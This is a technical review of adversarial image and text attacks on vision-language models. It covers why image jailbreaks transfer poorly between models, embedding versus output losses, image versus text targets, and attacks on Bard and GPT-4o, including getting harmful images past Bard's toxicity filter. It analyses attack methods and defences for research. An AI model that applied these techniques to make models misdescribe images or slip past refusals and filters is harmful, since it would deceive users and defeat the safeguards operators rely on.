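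They tested text attacks on 16 Prismatic models, optimising a piece of text on two surrogate models at a time and then trying it on the other 14 as victims. Success on the victims ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the victim used the same language model as the surrogates. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the models received no image. The experiment shows that text attacks can transfer between these VLMs, but it doesn't isolate the reason, because text also gives the search far fewer possibilities than an image does.

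The proof doesn't support the analogy. A VLM receives pixels and computes its own activations from them, so an adversarial image is an input attack. Two VLMs that gave the same answers to every image and prompt would be equally vulnerable to it, however differently their projectors represented the image. An image can therefore work on one VLM and fail on another only if the two respond differently to it, and the proof gives no reason to expect such differences to be larger for images than for text.

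Images from the Grounding-Driven Attack transferred to several VLMs, and attacks using ensembles of encoders have produced targeted misreadings in closed commercial models. These results are even harder to reconcile with a strong version of the claim, that images in general act like vectors inserted into an unfamiliar network. If they did, images that cause wrong descriptions should also fail to transfer.

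A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) proposes that adding an image can move a VLM's internal state away from refusal and towards compliance. An image optimised through the whole surrogate could produce this shift by exploiting details of the surrogate's particular projector and language model. The failure to transfer between one-stage and two-stage models fits this account, as does the successful transfer of perturbations added after the projector. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that image jailbreaks tend to lie in sharp regions of the surrogate's loss, where a slight change to the model can make them fail.

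However, the projector may not fully explain why these images fail to transfer. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of models that converts images and text into one shared set of tokens and has no projector like LLaVA's. Their images did not transfer between models either. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not test this.

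### Goal and loss change together

Attacks using an output loss transferred poorly between VLMs in the forty-model study, while embedding attacks have transferred better in other studies. This gap could come from the loss or from the goal of the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues used an output loss to obtain forbidden answers, while most embedding attacks try to make a model describe an image wrongly.

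To make VLMs describe an image wrongly, an attacker can match its embedding to that of a real picture that different models already recognise. Jailbreaks have no obvious embedding to match, because no ordinary photograph makes VLMs in general comply with every harmful request. This may be why researchers have mostly used output losses for jailbreaks, with the result that attacks with different goals also tend to use different losses.

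Forbidden answers are also harder to obtain for other reasons. The victim model may have been trained to refuse them, although safety training made no visible difference in the forty-model study. The image had to work with many requests, while an embedding attack usually makes a new image for each target. The answer also had to be both harmful and useful, whereas an untargeted attack on captions succeeds with almost any mistake.

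Gupta and colleagues name some of the same differences when they compare their results with successful attacks. Some of those attacks put meaningful content into the image, some only made the model's language more toxic, and some aimed at one particular output instead of general compliance. They write that it is unclear which of these differences determines whether an image transfers.

Schaeffer and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Bailey and colleagues to transfer images optimised on two VLMs for a goal other than jailbreaking. Those images did not transfer either, which suggests that transfer does not fail only because jailbreaks seek forbidden answers, but the test was small, with only two surrogate models.

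There is also evidence that attacks can transfer even when they aim for forbidden answers. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) pursued a similar goal using a different loss and constraints on the image, and got partial transfer to several open and closed models. Their figures need careful reading, because one victim model complied with 80% of the requests in one benchmark before any attack.

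The classifier experiments are another reason to doubt that VLMs are a special case. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their failures with the well-known transfer of adversarial images between classifiers, but much of the evidence for that transfer comes from untargeted attacks. A jailbreak is closer to a targeted attack, since the model has to give a particular kind of answer. Early targeted attacks with an output loss rarely transferred between classifiers either, but later ones transferred much better.

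An experiment must change the loss and keep the goal fixed to separate their effects. A 2023 test on Google Bard did this, with wrong descriptions as the goal.

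## AttackVLM and the choice between image and text targets

Attacks that match embeddings also differ in whether the target is text or an image. For example, an attacker who wants a VLM to describe a photograph of a street as a dog on a skateboard, and who uses CLIP as the surrogate, can target either that description or a picture of a dog on a skateboard. Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in a 2023 study usually called AttackVLM, after its code. The text target scored about twice as high as the image target on the surrogate, but the image target did better on all six VLMs they attacked, sometimes only slightly.

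### Two targets for one sentence

Both objectives start from a sentence *c* that the attacker wants the VLM to produce. Let *f* be the surrogate's image encoder, *g* its text encoder and *h* a model that generates a picture from a text. The attacker maximises one of these:

$$S_{\text{text}} = f(x+\delta)\cdot g(c), \qquad S_{\text{image}} = f(x+\delta)\cdot f(h(c))$$

The embeddings have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. The text target compares the altered photograph with the sentence. The image target compares it with a picture generated from the sentence and does not use the text encoder. A real photograph with a suitable caption can replace the generated picture.

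Zhao and colleagues added the image target because earlier research suggested that models like CLIP treat a sentence as a bag of words, representing which words occur but not how they relate to each other. The similarity such a model computes between an image and a sentence may therefore be a poor objective for an attack.

The clean images were ImageNet photographs, each paired with an unrelated target caption from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The image generator Stable Diffusion drew the target pictures from these captions. Each attack ran for 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

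### Scores on the surrogate

The first test measured how well each optimised image matched the target sentence on the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Clean photograph | Generated target picture | After image-target attack | After text-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
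| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |

With the image target, the altered photograph matched the sentence almost as well as the generated picture did, and with the text target it matched far better than the generated picture did.

The comparison favours the text target because that attack directly maximises the score being compared. The image-target attack is optimised only to match a picture, so there is no reason to expect it to exceed the picture's own score. But a slightly altered photograph of something else can match a sentence much better than a picture of what the sentence describes, so the extra similarity probably does not come from depicting the scene more accurately.

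### Scores on the victims

Zhao and colleagues then gave the images to six VLMs and compared each answer with the target sentence. The scores below are averages over five CLIP text encoders. They measure similarity between two texts, so they are on a different scale from the surrogate scores.

| Victim | Clean photograph | Text target | Image target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
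| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

On BLIP-2, the image target raised the score by 0.091 over the clean photographs, and the text target raised it by 0.031. On LLaVA, the rises were only 0.012 and 0.009, so the difference between them means little. The same is true of Img2Prompt. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether a few attacks succeeded completely or many answers moved slightly towards the target.

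The text-target scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for all five text encoders, which would be a strange coincidence for two different models and could be a copying error. MiniGPT-4 shows the same pattern as BLIP-2, so the reversal doesn't depend on the BLIP-2 scores.

### Victims that may have shared the surrogate's encoder

Zhao and colleagues name CLIP, EVA-CLIP (a larger encoder of the same type) and BLIP as surrogates, but they don't specify in the paper or in the instructions published with their code which surrogate they used against which victim. Without that information, it is only possible to list the pairs that would share an encoder.

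| Victim | Vision encoder | Surrogate that would share it |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, Img2Prompt | versions of BLIP's encoder | BLIP |
| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32, plus a second encoder | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
| BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | EVA-CLIP of the same size |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |

UniDiffuser, which generates both images and text, is the only victim model on which the text target had a large effect. This may be because it takes CLIP's final image embedding as part of its input, and both attacks optimise a vector of exactly this kind. That explanation would make sense if the surrogate was CLIP ViT-B/32, the encoder that Zhao and colleagues give as their example.

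The small effects on BLIP-2 suggest that the surrogate's encoder was different from BLIP-2's. *InstructTA* later ran both attacks with BLIP-2's own encoder as the surrogate, and the score rose by about 0.26 with either target. The two studies used different target texts, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's training brings matching pictures and captions together, so one might expect their embeddings to overlap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that they lie in two separate regions. They embedded 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions and measured the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

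$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(c_i) \right\rVert = 0.82$$

This is a large distance for vectors of length 1. Researchers call it the modality gap.

The gap exists before training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and the cones of two such encoders point in different directions. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain that training doesn't bring the cones together because the loss is already close to zero once every picture is closer to its own caption than to any other, even if all the captions are far away. They prove that, under certain conditions, training ends with the same vector separating every picture from its caption. This vector is at right angles to the differences among pictures and among captions, so it carries no information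 about what a picture shows.

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also attributes the gap to the training method rather than to any difference between pictures and language, and reports that further training with an adjusted loss can shrink it.

The gap could matter to an attack because, by a rough calculation, it accounts for about half of the squared distance between a sentence and a picture of it. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. The generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.313 to their sentences on CLIP ViT-B/32, so the average squared distance was 1.37. The gap of 0.82 has a square of 0.67. The estimate assumes that the gap was about the same size in both studies.

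An attack with a text target can therefore raise the similarity by adding content from the target or by moving the image towards the region where texts lie. In the simplified example below, the first coordinate measures how much of the target's content an embedding has, and the second is −0.4 for ordinary images and 0.4 for texts. The target sentence is at (1, 0.4) and the target picture is at (1, −0.4). Similarity here is the dot product of two embeddings, without scaling them to length 1.

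| Embedding | Match to the sentence | Match to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image (0, −0.4) | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Image A (0.8, −0.4) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Image B (0.5, 0.4) | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Target picture (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 1.16 |

Image A has more of the target's content than image B, but B has crossed the gap between image and text embeddings. B scores slightly higher with the text target, while A scores much higher with the image target. If a victim model responds only to the content, A is the better adversarial image.

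Chowers and colleagues show that shifting CLIP's text embeddings along the gap between text and image embeddings can raise or lower its accuracy, so the gap direction carries some content. AttackVLM's scores also don't measure how much of the text target's success on the surrogate came from crossing the gap.

The image target avoids the gap between image and text embeddings, but similarity between two pictures isn't necessarily reliable either, because CLIP's training compares pictures only with texts. *Cross the Gap* (2025) found that CLIP's similarities between inputs of the same type are poorly aligned. In one test, searching for similar captions worked better after the researchers converted the query caption into an image-type embedding.

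### Sentences as bags of words

Zhao and colleagues doubted the text target because of *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave models an image and two captions, one with its attributes swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time and BLIP 88% (guessing would give 50%). Shuffling a caption's words also only slightly reduced models' accuracy at finding the matching image. Training that rewards matching images with captions therefore does little to encourage a model to learn word order.

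Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, located the problem more precisely. They used artificial scenes with two objects and trained linear classifiers to read each object's colour from CLIP's embeddings. The classifiers were right 96% of the time with image embeddings and 100% with text embeddings, but CLIP was right only 56% of the time when it had to match the same kind of image to one of two captions. Both embeddings contain the information about which colour belongs to which object, but the comparison between them doesn't use it.

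This is a reason to expect better results from an image target. The embedding of a picture with an orange square and a blue triangle encodes which shape is orange, and an attack that matches it closely should reproduce those colors. An attack that matches the sentence might produce a blue square and an orange triangle and score almost as well as if the colors were correct.

But mixed-up attributes don't explain the results on the victims very well. If they were the main problem, a victim's answer would still include the right objects, and it would resemble the target sentence much more than an answer about an unrelated photograph would. BLIP-2's score with the text target was only 0.031 above the score for clean photographs, so for most images the target's content probably didn't appear in the answer at all.

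The generated picture may also have lost the same information. Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that generators with such an encoder often fail to depict the relations in a description correctly.

### Both targets with the victim's own encoder

Zhao and colleagues attribute the text target's poor transfer to overfitting. This is plausible because, on the surrogate, the adversarial image matches the target sentence twice as well as a picture of what the sentence describes, and there is no reason to expect different encoders to agree on such an image.

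If overfitting to the encoder is the cause, the text target should no longer do worse than the image target when surrogate and victim share the encoder. *InstructTA* tests this, although its main purpose was to introduce a different attack. For each of six victims, it used the victim's own vision encoder for both objectives, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The target texts were GPT-4V's answers to questions about COCO photographs. GPT-4 judged how many of the 1,000 attacks succeeded.

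| Victim | Score, clean | Score, text target | Score, image target | Successes, text target | Successes, image target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.303 | 0.559 | 0.560 | 401 | 414 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.349 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 233 | 223 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.343 | 0.606 | 0.615 | 121 | 128 |
| CogVLM | 0.318 | 0.505 | 0.512 | 71 | 63 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.372 | 0.421 | 0.406 | 18 | 10 |
| Otter | 0.302 | 0.372 | 0.362 | 17 | 18 |

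The reversal has disappeared. The image and text targets each score higher on three of the six victim models, and the differences in successes are small enough to be due to chance. This fits the overfitting explanation well.

It also counts against the simplest version of the gap explanation, in which an attack with a text target wastes part of its budget on crossing the gap. If that were right, the text target should do worse with a shared encoder too. A narrower version remains possible, in which the changes that move an image across the gap are specific to one encoder. The gap may also have been smaller in these tests, because the encoders were mostly larger than CLIP ViT-B/32. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the gap generally shrinks as encoders grow, although it widened slightly when the largest image encoders were paired with the largest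 text encoders.

The test provides little evidence about bags of words. GPT-4 had to decide whether two texts described the same objects or things, so it could accept an answer that named the right objects with the wrong attributes.

A shared encoder doesn't guarantee success either. On LLaVA 1.5, the attacks had access to the exact encoder but succeeded on at most 18 of 1,000 images. This may be partly because LLaVA uses the patch tokens, while both objectives optimise the final embedding. AttackVLM's weak results on LLaVA therefore don't show that its surrogate had a different encoder.

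An image target can only be as good as the target picture, a weakness the slides by Zhao and colleagues also mention. In an example from *InstructTA*, the target text described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes and one man. The attack made LLaVA 1.5 mention giraffes, but not the people. A text target would not have had this problem, and the two kinds of target may complement each other. The full *InstructTA* attack matches both a generated picture and the target text, and removing the text lowered its success on BLIP-2 from 51.9% to 47.2%.

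Two later studies repeated the comparison, one with equal ensembles for both targets and the other, in 2026, with both of the original objectives.

### Queries to the victim

AttackVLM gets its highest scores by adding a step that queries the victim model. Starting from the image-target result, it sends the victim many slightly noisy copies of the image and compares each answer with the target sentence. Noise that brings the answer closer to the target shows which way to change the pixels. Averaging over many copies estimates the gradient, which the attacker can't compute directly because the victim's weights are hidden.

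This step raised the score from 0.543 to 0.638 on BLIP-2, from 0.400 to 0.542 on LLaVA and from 0.476 to 0.791 on Img2Prompt. These gains are not evidence of transfer between models, because the attacker optimised the image with repeated access to the victim model. Some of the gain may also be specific to the measure, because the step optimises the similarity between two texts according to a CLIP text encoder, and Zhao and colleagues report the same kind of score.

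It is unclear how much the queries depend on the transferred image. When *InstructTA* used queries alone, starting from clean photographs, scores on its six victim models rose by no more than 0.006, which suggests that queries need a good starting point. But on LLaVA and Img2Prompt, Zhao and colleagues started from images that scored barely better than clean photographs on average, and the queries still raised the scores by 0.142 and 0.315.

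## The 2023 test of embedding and text losses on Google Bard

Google's chatbot Bard began accepting images in July 2023. Two months later, in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to make it describe photographs wrongly. They made some adversarial images with a loss on the embeddings of vision encoders and others with a loss on the text output of open VLMs. The embedding attack succeeded 22% of the time and the text attack 10%. This comparison holds the goal constant, unlike the one between failed image jailbreaks and successful embedding attacks. But the two attacks on Bard used different surrogates, and only the text attack had a target, so the difference in loss may not explain the whole gap.

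### The two attacks

In the embedding attack, the attacker moves the image's embedding as far as possible from the clean one on several encoders *f<sub>i</sub>* at once:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i \lVert f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The surrogates were ViT-B/16 (a transformer trained to classify images), CLIP and the vision encoder of BLIP-2.

In the text attack, the attacker chooses a sentence that doesn't fit the photograph, then alters the photograph to make several complete VLMs (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) as likely as possible to output that sentence. The loss is the same as in the forty-model study, except that it uses a single wrong description instead of many forbidden answers. An untargeted version would be awkward because a photograph has many correct descriptions, and making one unlikely leaves the others available.

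Both attacks had a budget of 16/255 and ran for 500 steps on 100 photographs. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong. The text attack therefore didn't have to make Bard produce the chosen sentence, so its 10% is not a targeted success rate.

### An optimiser for ensembles

The search method, SSA-CWA, combines two techniques. SSA randomly alters the frequencies in the image at each step, which is a form of input augmentation. CWA, the Common Weakness Attack, comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. They approximate the loss of each surrogate around *p<sub>i</sub>*, the nearest point where that surrogate's loss is lowest:

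$$L_i(x) \approx L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i\, (x-p_i)$$

The matrix *H<sub>i</sub>* describes how sharply the loss curves there. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can gain little from the first term, because the low points of large networks tend to be about equally low. The attacker can instead reduce the second term by finding a region where the loss is flat and the surrogates' low points lie close together.

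Suppose an image is a single number and the losses of two surrogates are lowest at −1 and 1. If both losses have a curvature of 4, an image at 0 has a loss of ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 above the minimum on each surrogate. In another region, where the low points are half a unit away on either side of the image and the curvature is 1, the loss is ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125 above the minimum. A victim whose low point is nearby should also have a low loss in the second region.

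To find such regions, each step of CWA first moves the image slightly in the direction that makes the attack worse. From there it takes a small step for each surrogate in turn, scaling each surrogate's gradient to length 1, and the total movement sets the direction of the real step. Without this scaling, an encoder with embeddings ten times as long could contribute a hundred times as much to the embedding loss, which is a sum of squared distances.

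### Results on Bard

| | Embedding attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss computed from | the vision encoder's output | the probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Aim | away from the clean embedding | towards a chosen sentence |
| Surrogates | ViT-B/16, CLIP, BLIP-2's encoder | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 |
| Bard got the main object wrong | 22% | 10% |
| Bard rejected the image | 5% | 1% |

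Bard rejected 1% of the unaltered photographs and identified the main object in all the others. It had filters for faces and toxic content, and some of the embedding images may have triggered one by accident. Leaving out the rejected images barely changes the comparison, with success rates of 23% for the embedding loss and 10% for the text loss.

A 12-point gap on 100 images is probably not due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 points.

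In the forty-model study, images trained on output text had almost no effect on VLMs outside the ensemble, even those that shared an encoder with a surrogate. A similar loss produced wrong descriptions 10% of the time on Bard, a closed system. This is likely in part because the goal was easier, and the augmentation in SSA may also have helped. Some of the errors could also have occurred because the perturbation made the photographs harder to read. The published results don't rule this out, because their only baseline is unaltered photographs.

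### Differences other than the loss

The text attack used three VLMs that effectively shared one vision encoder. According to the benchmark *LVLM-eHub* (2023), InstructBLIP starts from a trained BLIP-2 and leaves its ViT-g/14 image encoder unchanged, and MiniGPT-4 also loads BLIP-2's vision encoder. MiniGPT-4 reuses BLIP-2's Q-Former too, the module that condenses the encoder's output before it reaches the language model. The ensemble therefore varied mostly in its language models. The embedding attack used the same BLIP-2 encoder plus two others with different training.

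This difference could matter a lot because Chen and colleagues report that CWA works especially well when at least one surrogate resembles the victim, and an ensemble with more kinds of encoder has more chances of a match. In one of their tests the surrogates were too similar. All four were ResNets, and adding CWA to SSA improved transfer to most ordinary convolutional networks but reduced it on all three transformers they tested. On ViT-B/16, the success rate fell from 81.4% to 71.7%. The text attack may have had the same problem, if Bard's vision system was unlike BLIP-2's.

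Dong and colleagues varied the set of encoders for the embedding attack, but they used only 20 images, so each success changed the success rate by five percentage points. Twenty images are too few to estimate how much of the 12-point gap came from the variety of encoders.

The two attacks also have different aims. Any wrong main object counted as a success, so the text attack got credit for near misses, which makes the scoring fairer. Its search was still harder, because it had to move each photograph towards one particular sentence, while the embedding attack could move it in whichever direction its encoders were most sensitive to. A perturbation that moves the photograph only halfway to that sentence on Bard might leave the original object recognisable.

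The first difference would be easy to remove by running the embedding attack on BLIP-2's encoder alone. Both attacks would then use the same vision encoder, so any remaining gap would have to come from the loss or the aim. The attacker could separate those two by also giving the embedding attack a target, such as a picture matching the chosen sentence. If the embedding attack still did better, that would be much stronger evidence for measuring the loss at the encoder.

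### The same loss with other settings

Chen and colleagues had also tested Bard, using the same embedding loss, the same three encoders and 100 photographs from the same dataset. Their attacks ran for 10 steps instead of 500. They sorted Bard's failures into misdescription, refusal and a third category, "blindness", which they illustrate with an example but don't define.

| Bard's failure | SSA at 32/255 | SSA-CWA at 32/255 | SSA-CWA at 16/255 |
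|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescription | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Blindness | 36% | 38% | 27% |
| Refusal | 1% | 4% | 4% |

At 16/255, Bard misdescribed 12% of the images, compared with 22% in the later test. The extra steps probably explain some of the difference, but the two studies may also have classified the answers differently. At 32/255, adding CWA raised the misdescription rate by 8 percentage points, and doubling the budget with SSA-CWA raised it by 16.

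Ordinary changes to the search and the scoring, with the loss unchanged, therefore moved the result by about as much as the gap between the two losses. This doesn't invalidate the comparison by Dong and colleagues, because they used the same search and scoring for both attacks. But the 22% depends on the search and scoring as well as on the embedding loss, and the text attack's 10% might also change considerably with a different search.

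### Other systems and defences

Dong and colleagues then tried the embedding images on other commercial chatbots. Baidu's ERNIE Bot misdescribed 86% of them and Microsoft's Bing Chat 26%. Bing Chat also rejected 30% of the images, so it misdescribed about 37% of those it accepted. In October 2023 they added a result for OpenAI's GPT-4V, which their code repository, *Attack Bard* (2023), lists as 45%.

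These tests show that the embedding images also worked on systems other than Bard, though the systems differed greatly in how they responded to the same perturbations. Dong and colleagues tried only the embedding images on the other systems, so it remains unknown whether the text attack would also have done worse than the embedding attack on ERNIE Bot or GPT-4V.

In a test with 100 violent or pornographic pictures, the embedding attack also got 36% of the altered versions past Bard's toxicity detector, and Bard described them. An untargeted embedding loss does not use captions, so it makes sense that the same approach can disturb other systems that rely on an image's general content.

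Dong and colleagues doubted that adversarial training would suit large models, because it tends to reduce accuracy, often takes at least ten times as long as ordinary training, and may not protect against other kinds of perturbation. They considered it more promising to clean images before the model receives them, for example with a diffusion model. But in classifier experiments by Chen and colleagues, SSA-CWA, the optimiser used on Bard, fooled a ResNet-50 protected by one such method, DiffPure, on 97.5% of images. Cleaning with a diffusion model may therefore offer little protection against this optimiser, at least at a budget of 16/255.

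A later defence, *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024), tries to detect the altered images instead. It feeds a VLM's caption to an image generator and compares the embeddings of the generated picture and the input image, which should be dissimilar if the caption is wrong. It compares two pictures rather than a picture and a caption because of the same bag-of-words problem that led Zhao and colleagues to try an image target.

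Fares and colleagues tested the method on images from the Bard attack, with BLIP-2 as the victim. Detection accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 95.2%, depending on how many encoders they used for the comparison and how much noise they added to the encoders' weights. BLIP-2 was a surrogate in the original study, so this tests detection of a successful attack more than transfer. The method also relies on the caption being clearly wrong, because an attack that changed only a small detail would leave the two pictures more alike.

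### Bard's unknown image system

Bard may not have processed images the way an open VLM does. Before the image feature launched, Google wrote that Lens, its visual search tool, would work "behind the scenes" to help Bard understand pictures. The launch announcement, *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023), described the feature as bringing Lens's capabilities into Bard. Neither post explains what Lens passed to the language model.

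If Lens supplied labels or a written description, Bard's language model never received visual tokens like those in BLIP-2 or MiniGPT-4. The text attack would then have fitted its images partly to a connection between encoder and language model that Bard didn't have. The embedding attack used only vision encoders, so it would have avoided this problem. The gap between the two attacks might have been smaller on a victim model built like LLaVA. This explanation doesn't apply if Lens passed visual tokens to the language model.

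The experiment can't be repeated on the same system. In February 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced that Google was renaming the chatbot after its newer family of models. The other services have also changed since 2023, so none of these success rates estimates how current models would respond. In December 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* still cited the 22% figure as evidence that closed models "remain vulnerable", but that claim needs tests on current models.

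## Combining text and image targets against GPT-4o

After AttackVLM, most transfer attacks on VLMs used an image as the target, as *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* notes. *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) returned to the text target and also tried combining the two. On GPT-4o, a closed model OpenAI released in 2024, the text target succeeded on 74% of images and the image target on 82%. A weighted sum of the two reached 92%, and a version that removes conflicts between them reached 96%. These rates probably come from only 50 images, which is too few to be sure of the ranking.

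### Four versions of one attack

All four versions used the same three CLIP surrogates, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The version with only an image target is M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. It compares a random crop of the altered image with the target at every step. The target sentences and pictures came from COCO and Stable Diffusion, as in AttackVLM. GPT-4o described each altered photograph in a short sentence, then scored how similar the description was to the target caption. A score above 0.3 counted as a success.

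| Target | Success on GPT-4o | Images, if out of 50 | CLIP score of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 74% | 37 | 0.554 |
| Image | 82% | 41 | 0.567 |
| Weighted sum | 92% | 46 | 0.590 |
| Weighted sum, conflicts removed | 96% | 48 | 0.610 |

Huang and colleagues write that they selected 200 photographs. With 200, a success rate could be any multiple of 0.5%, but all 30 separate rates in their results are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 photographs.

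If so, only four images separate the text target from the image target. A gap that large, in either direction, would occur by chance at least 12% of the time if the two targets were equally good. The last two rows differ by only two images, which means very little. The seven-image gap between the image target and the final version is harder to attribute to chance.

Removing conflicts also raised success rates over the image target on BLIP-2, LLaVA and Google's Gemini 2.0, but by only 2 to 6 points. The CLIP scores are more convincing because they don't depend on a threshold and rose by similar amounts on all four victim models (0.033 to 0.045).

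The threshold of 0.3 seems lenient. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also ran M-Attack against GPT-4o with three CLIP surrogates, the same budget and 300 steps. They used 100 images and had GPT-4 judge the answers, and the targeted success rate was 47% instead of 82%. Yet the average CLIP score was 0.571, close to the 0.567 in the earlier table. The images probably worked about equally well in both studies, and the judges applied different standards for success. Wang and colleagues' own attack had a success rate of 79%, with a CLIP score of 0.610, the same as the version with a 96% success rate.

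### Why the two targets conflict

To draw "a photo of a dog", an image generator has to choose details the text doesn't specify, such as the breed and the background. An attack that matches the generated picture will also push the adversarial image toward those details. Huang and colleagues suspected that this wastes effort or even moves the adversarial image away from the text.

They checked this by computing two gradients at each step, one for similarity to the picture and one for similarity to the sentence. If the cosine between them is negative, a small step along one gradient reduces the other similarity. They counted such conflicts during the weighted-sum attack, this time on 200 samples.

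| Step | Samples in conflict | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (15.5%) | 0.267 |
| 150 | 153 (76.5%) | −0.148 |
| 299 | 167 (83.5%) | −0.204 |

Their explanation is that the search first establishes the broad content that the picture and sentence share, then turns to textures and other fine details that only the picture contains. They give two examples in which the image target went wrong. For a cart loaded with luggage, the victim model's description changed from a sailboat's mast and a distorted city to a blue luggage cart once they removed the conflicts. For a red fire hydrant with vehicles behind it, the description changed from pipes and a fence to a row of valves and yellow hydrants.

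The rise in conflicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would happen with almost any two targets. Suppose one target lies to the north-east and the other to the north-west. At first both gradients point roughly north. Once the search has gone as far north as it usefully can, only the disagreement between east and west is left. At the best compromise, the weighted gradients cancel exactly:

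$$\alpha\, g_I + (1-\alpha)\, g_T = 0$$

Here *g<sub>I</sub>* is the gradient for the picture, *g<sub>T</sub>* the gradient for the sentence, and *α* the weight on the picture. The two gradients then point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 however good both targets are. The pixel budget and the random crops keep a real search from settling at such a point, but the gradients should still tend to oppose each other more as the search proceeds. Two pictures drawn from the same sentence, or two wordings of it, would make a useful control. Huang and colleagues report neither.

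The target text may also cause some of the conflict with the target image. Part of the text gradient may move the adversarial image across the modality gap without changing what it seems to show, in which case the target image's gradient would correctly oppose that part. Huang and colleagues treat the text as the purest statement of the goal, but the best weight they found for the target image, in tests on BLIP-2, was 0.7.

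### Removing the conflicting part

When the two gradients conflict, Huang and colleagues subtract from the picture's gradient the part that points against the sentence's gradient:

$$g_I' = g_I - \frac{g_I \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_T \rVert^2}\, g_T \quad \text{if } g_I \cdot g_T < 0$$

Otherwise they leave it unchanged. The attack then follows 0.7 *g<sub>I</sub>′* + 0.3 *g<sub>T</sub>*. The method adapts PCGrad, a technique for training one network on several tasks, but corrects only one of the two gradients.

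Take an image with two pixels, a text gradient of (2, 0) and a picture gradient of (−1, 3).

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Text gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Picture gradient | −1 | 3 |
| Part to remove | −1 | 0 |
| Picture gradient without it | 0 | 3 |
| Plain weighted sum | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Weighted sum, conflict removed | 0.6 | 2.1 |

For the first pixel, the plain sum is −0.1, which is the wrong direction for the sentence, and the corrected sum is 0.6, which is the right direction. Because the search uses only the signs, the plain sum lowers the pixel by a full step even though its value is small, and the corrected sum raises it by a full step.

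The corrected gradient is constructed so that it never points against the text gradient, and Huang and colleagues say this guarantees steady progress towards the target sentence. Taking the sign of each value in the gradient can break that guarantee, because many pixels with small values may then outweigh a few with large ones.

The correction subtracts a multiple of −*g<sub>T</sub>*, which is the same as adding a multiple of *g<sub>T</sub>*. The corrected direction is therefore still a weighted sum of the two original gradients, with more weight on the text. In the example, raising the text weight from 0.3 to 0.65 gives the same result: 0.7 × (−1, 3) + 0.65 × (2, 0) = (0.6, 2.1).

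The method therefore gives the text target more weight the more strongly the two targets conflict. Since conflicts become more frequent during the search, the text target's weight should generally be higher towards the end. A fixed schedule that raises this weight over the 300 steps might work just as well, but the published comparison includes only a constant weight.

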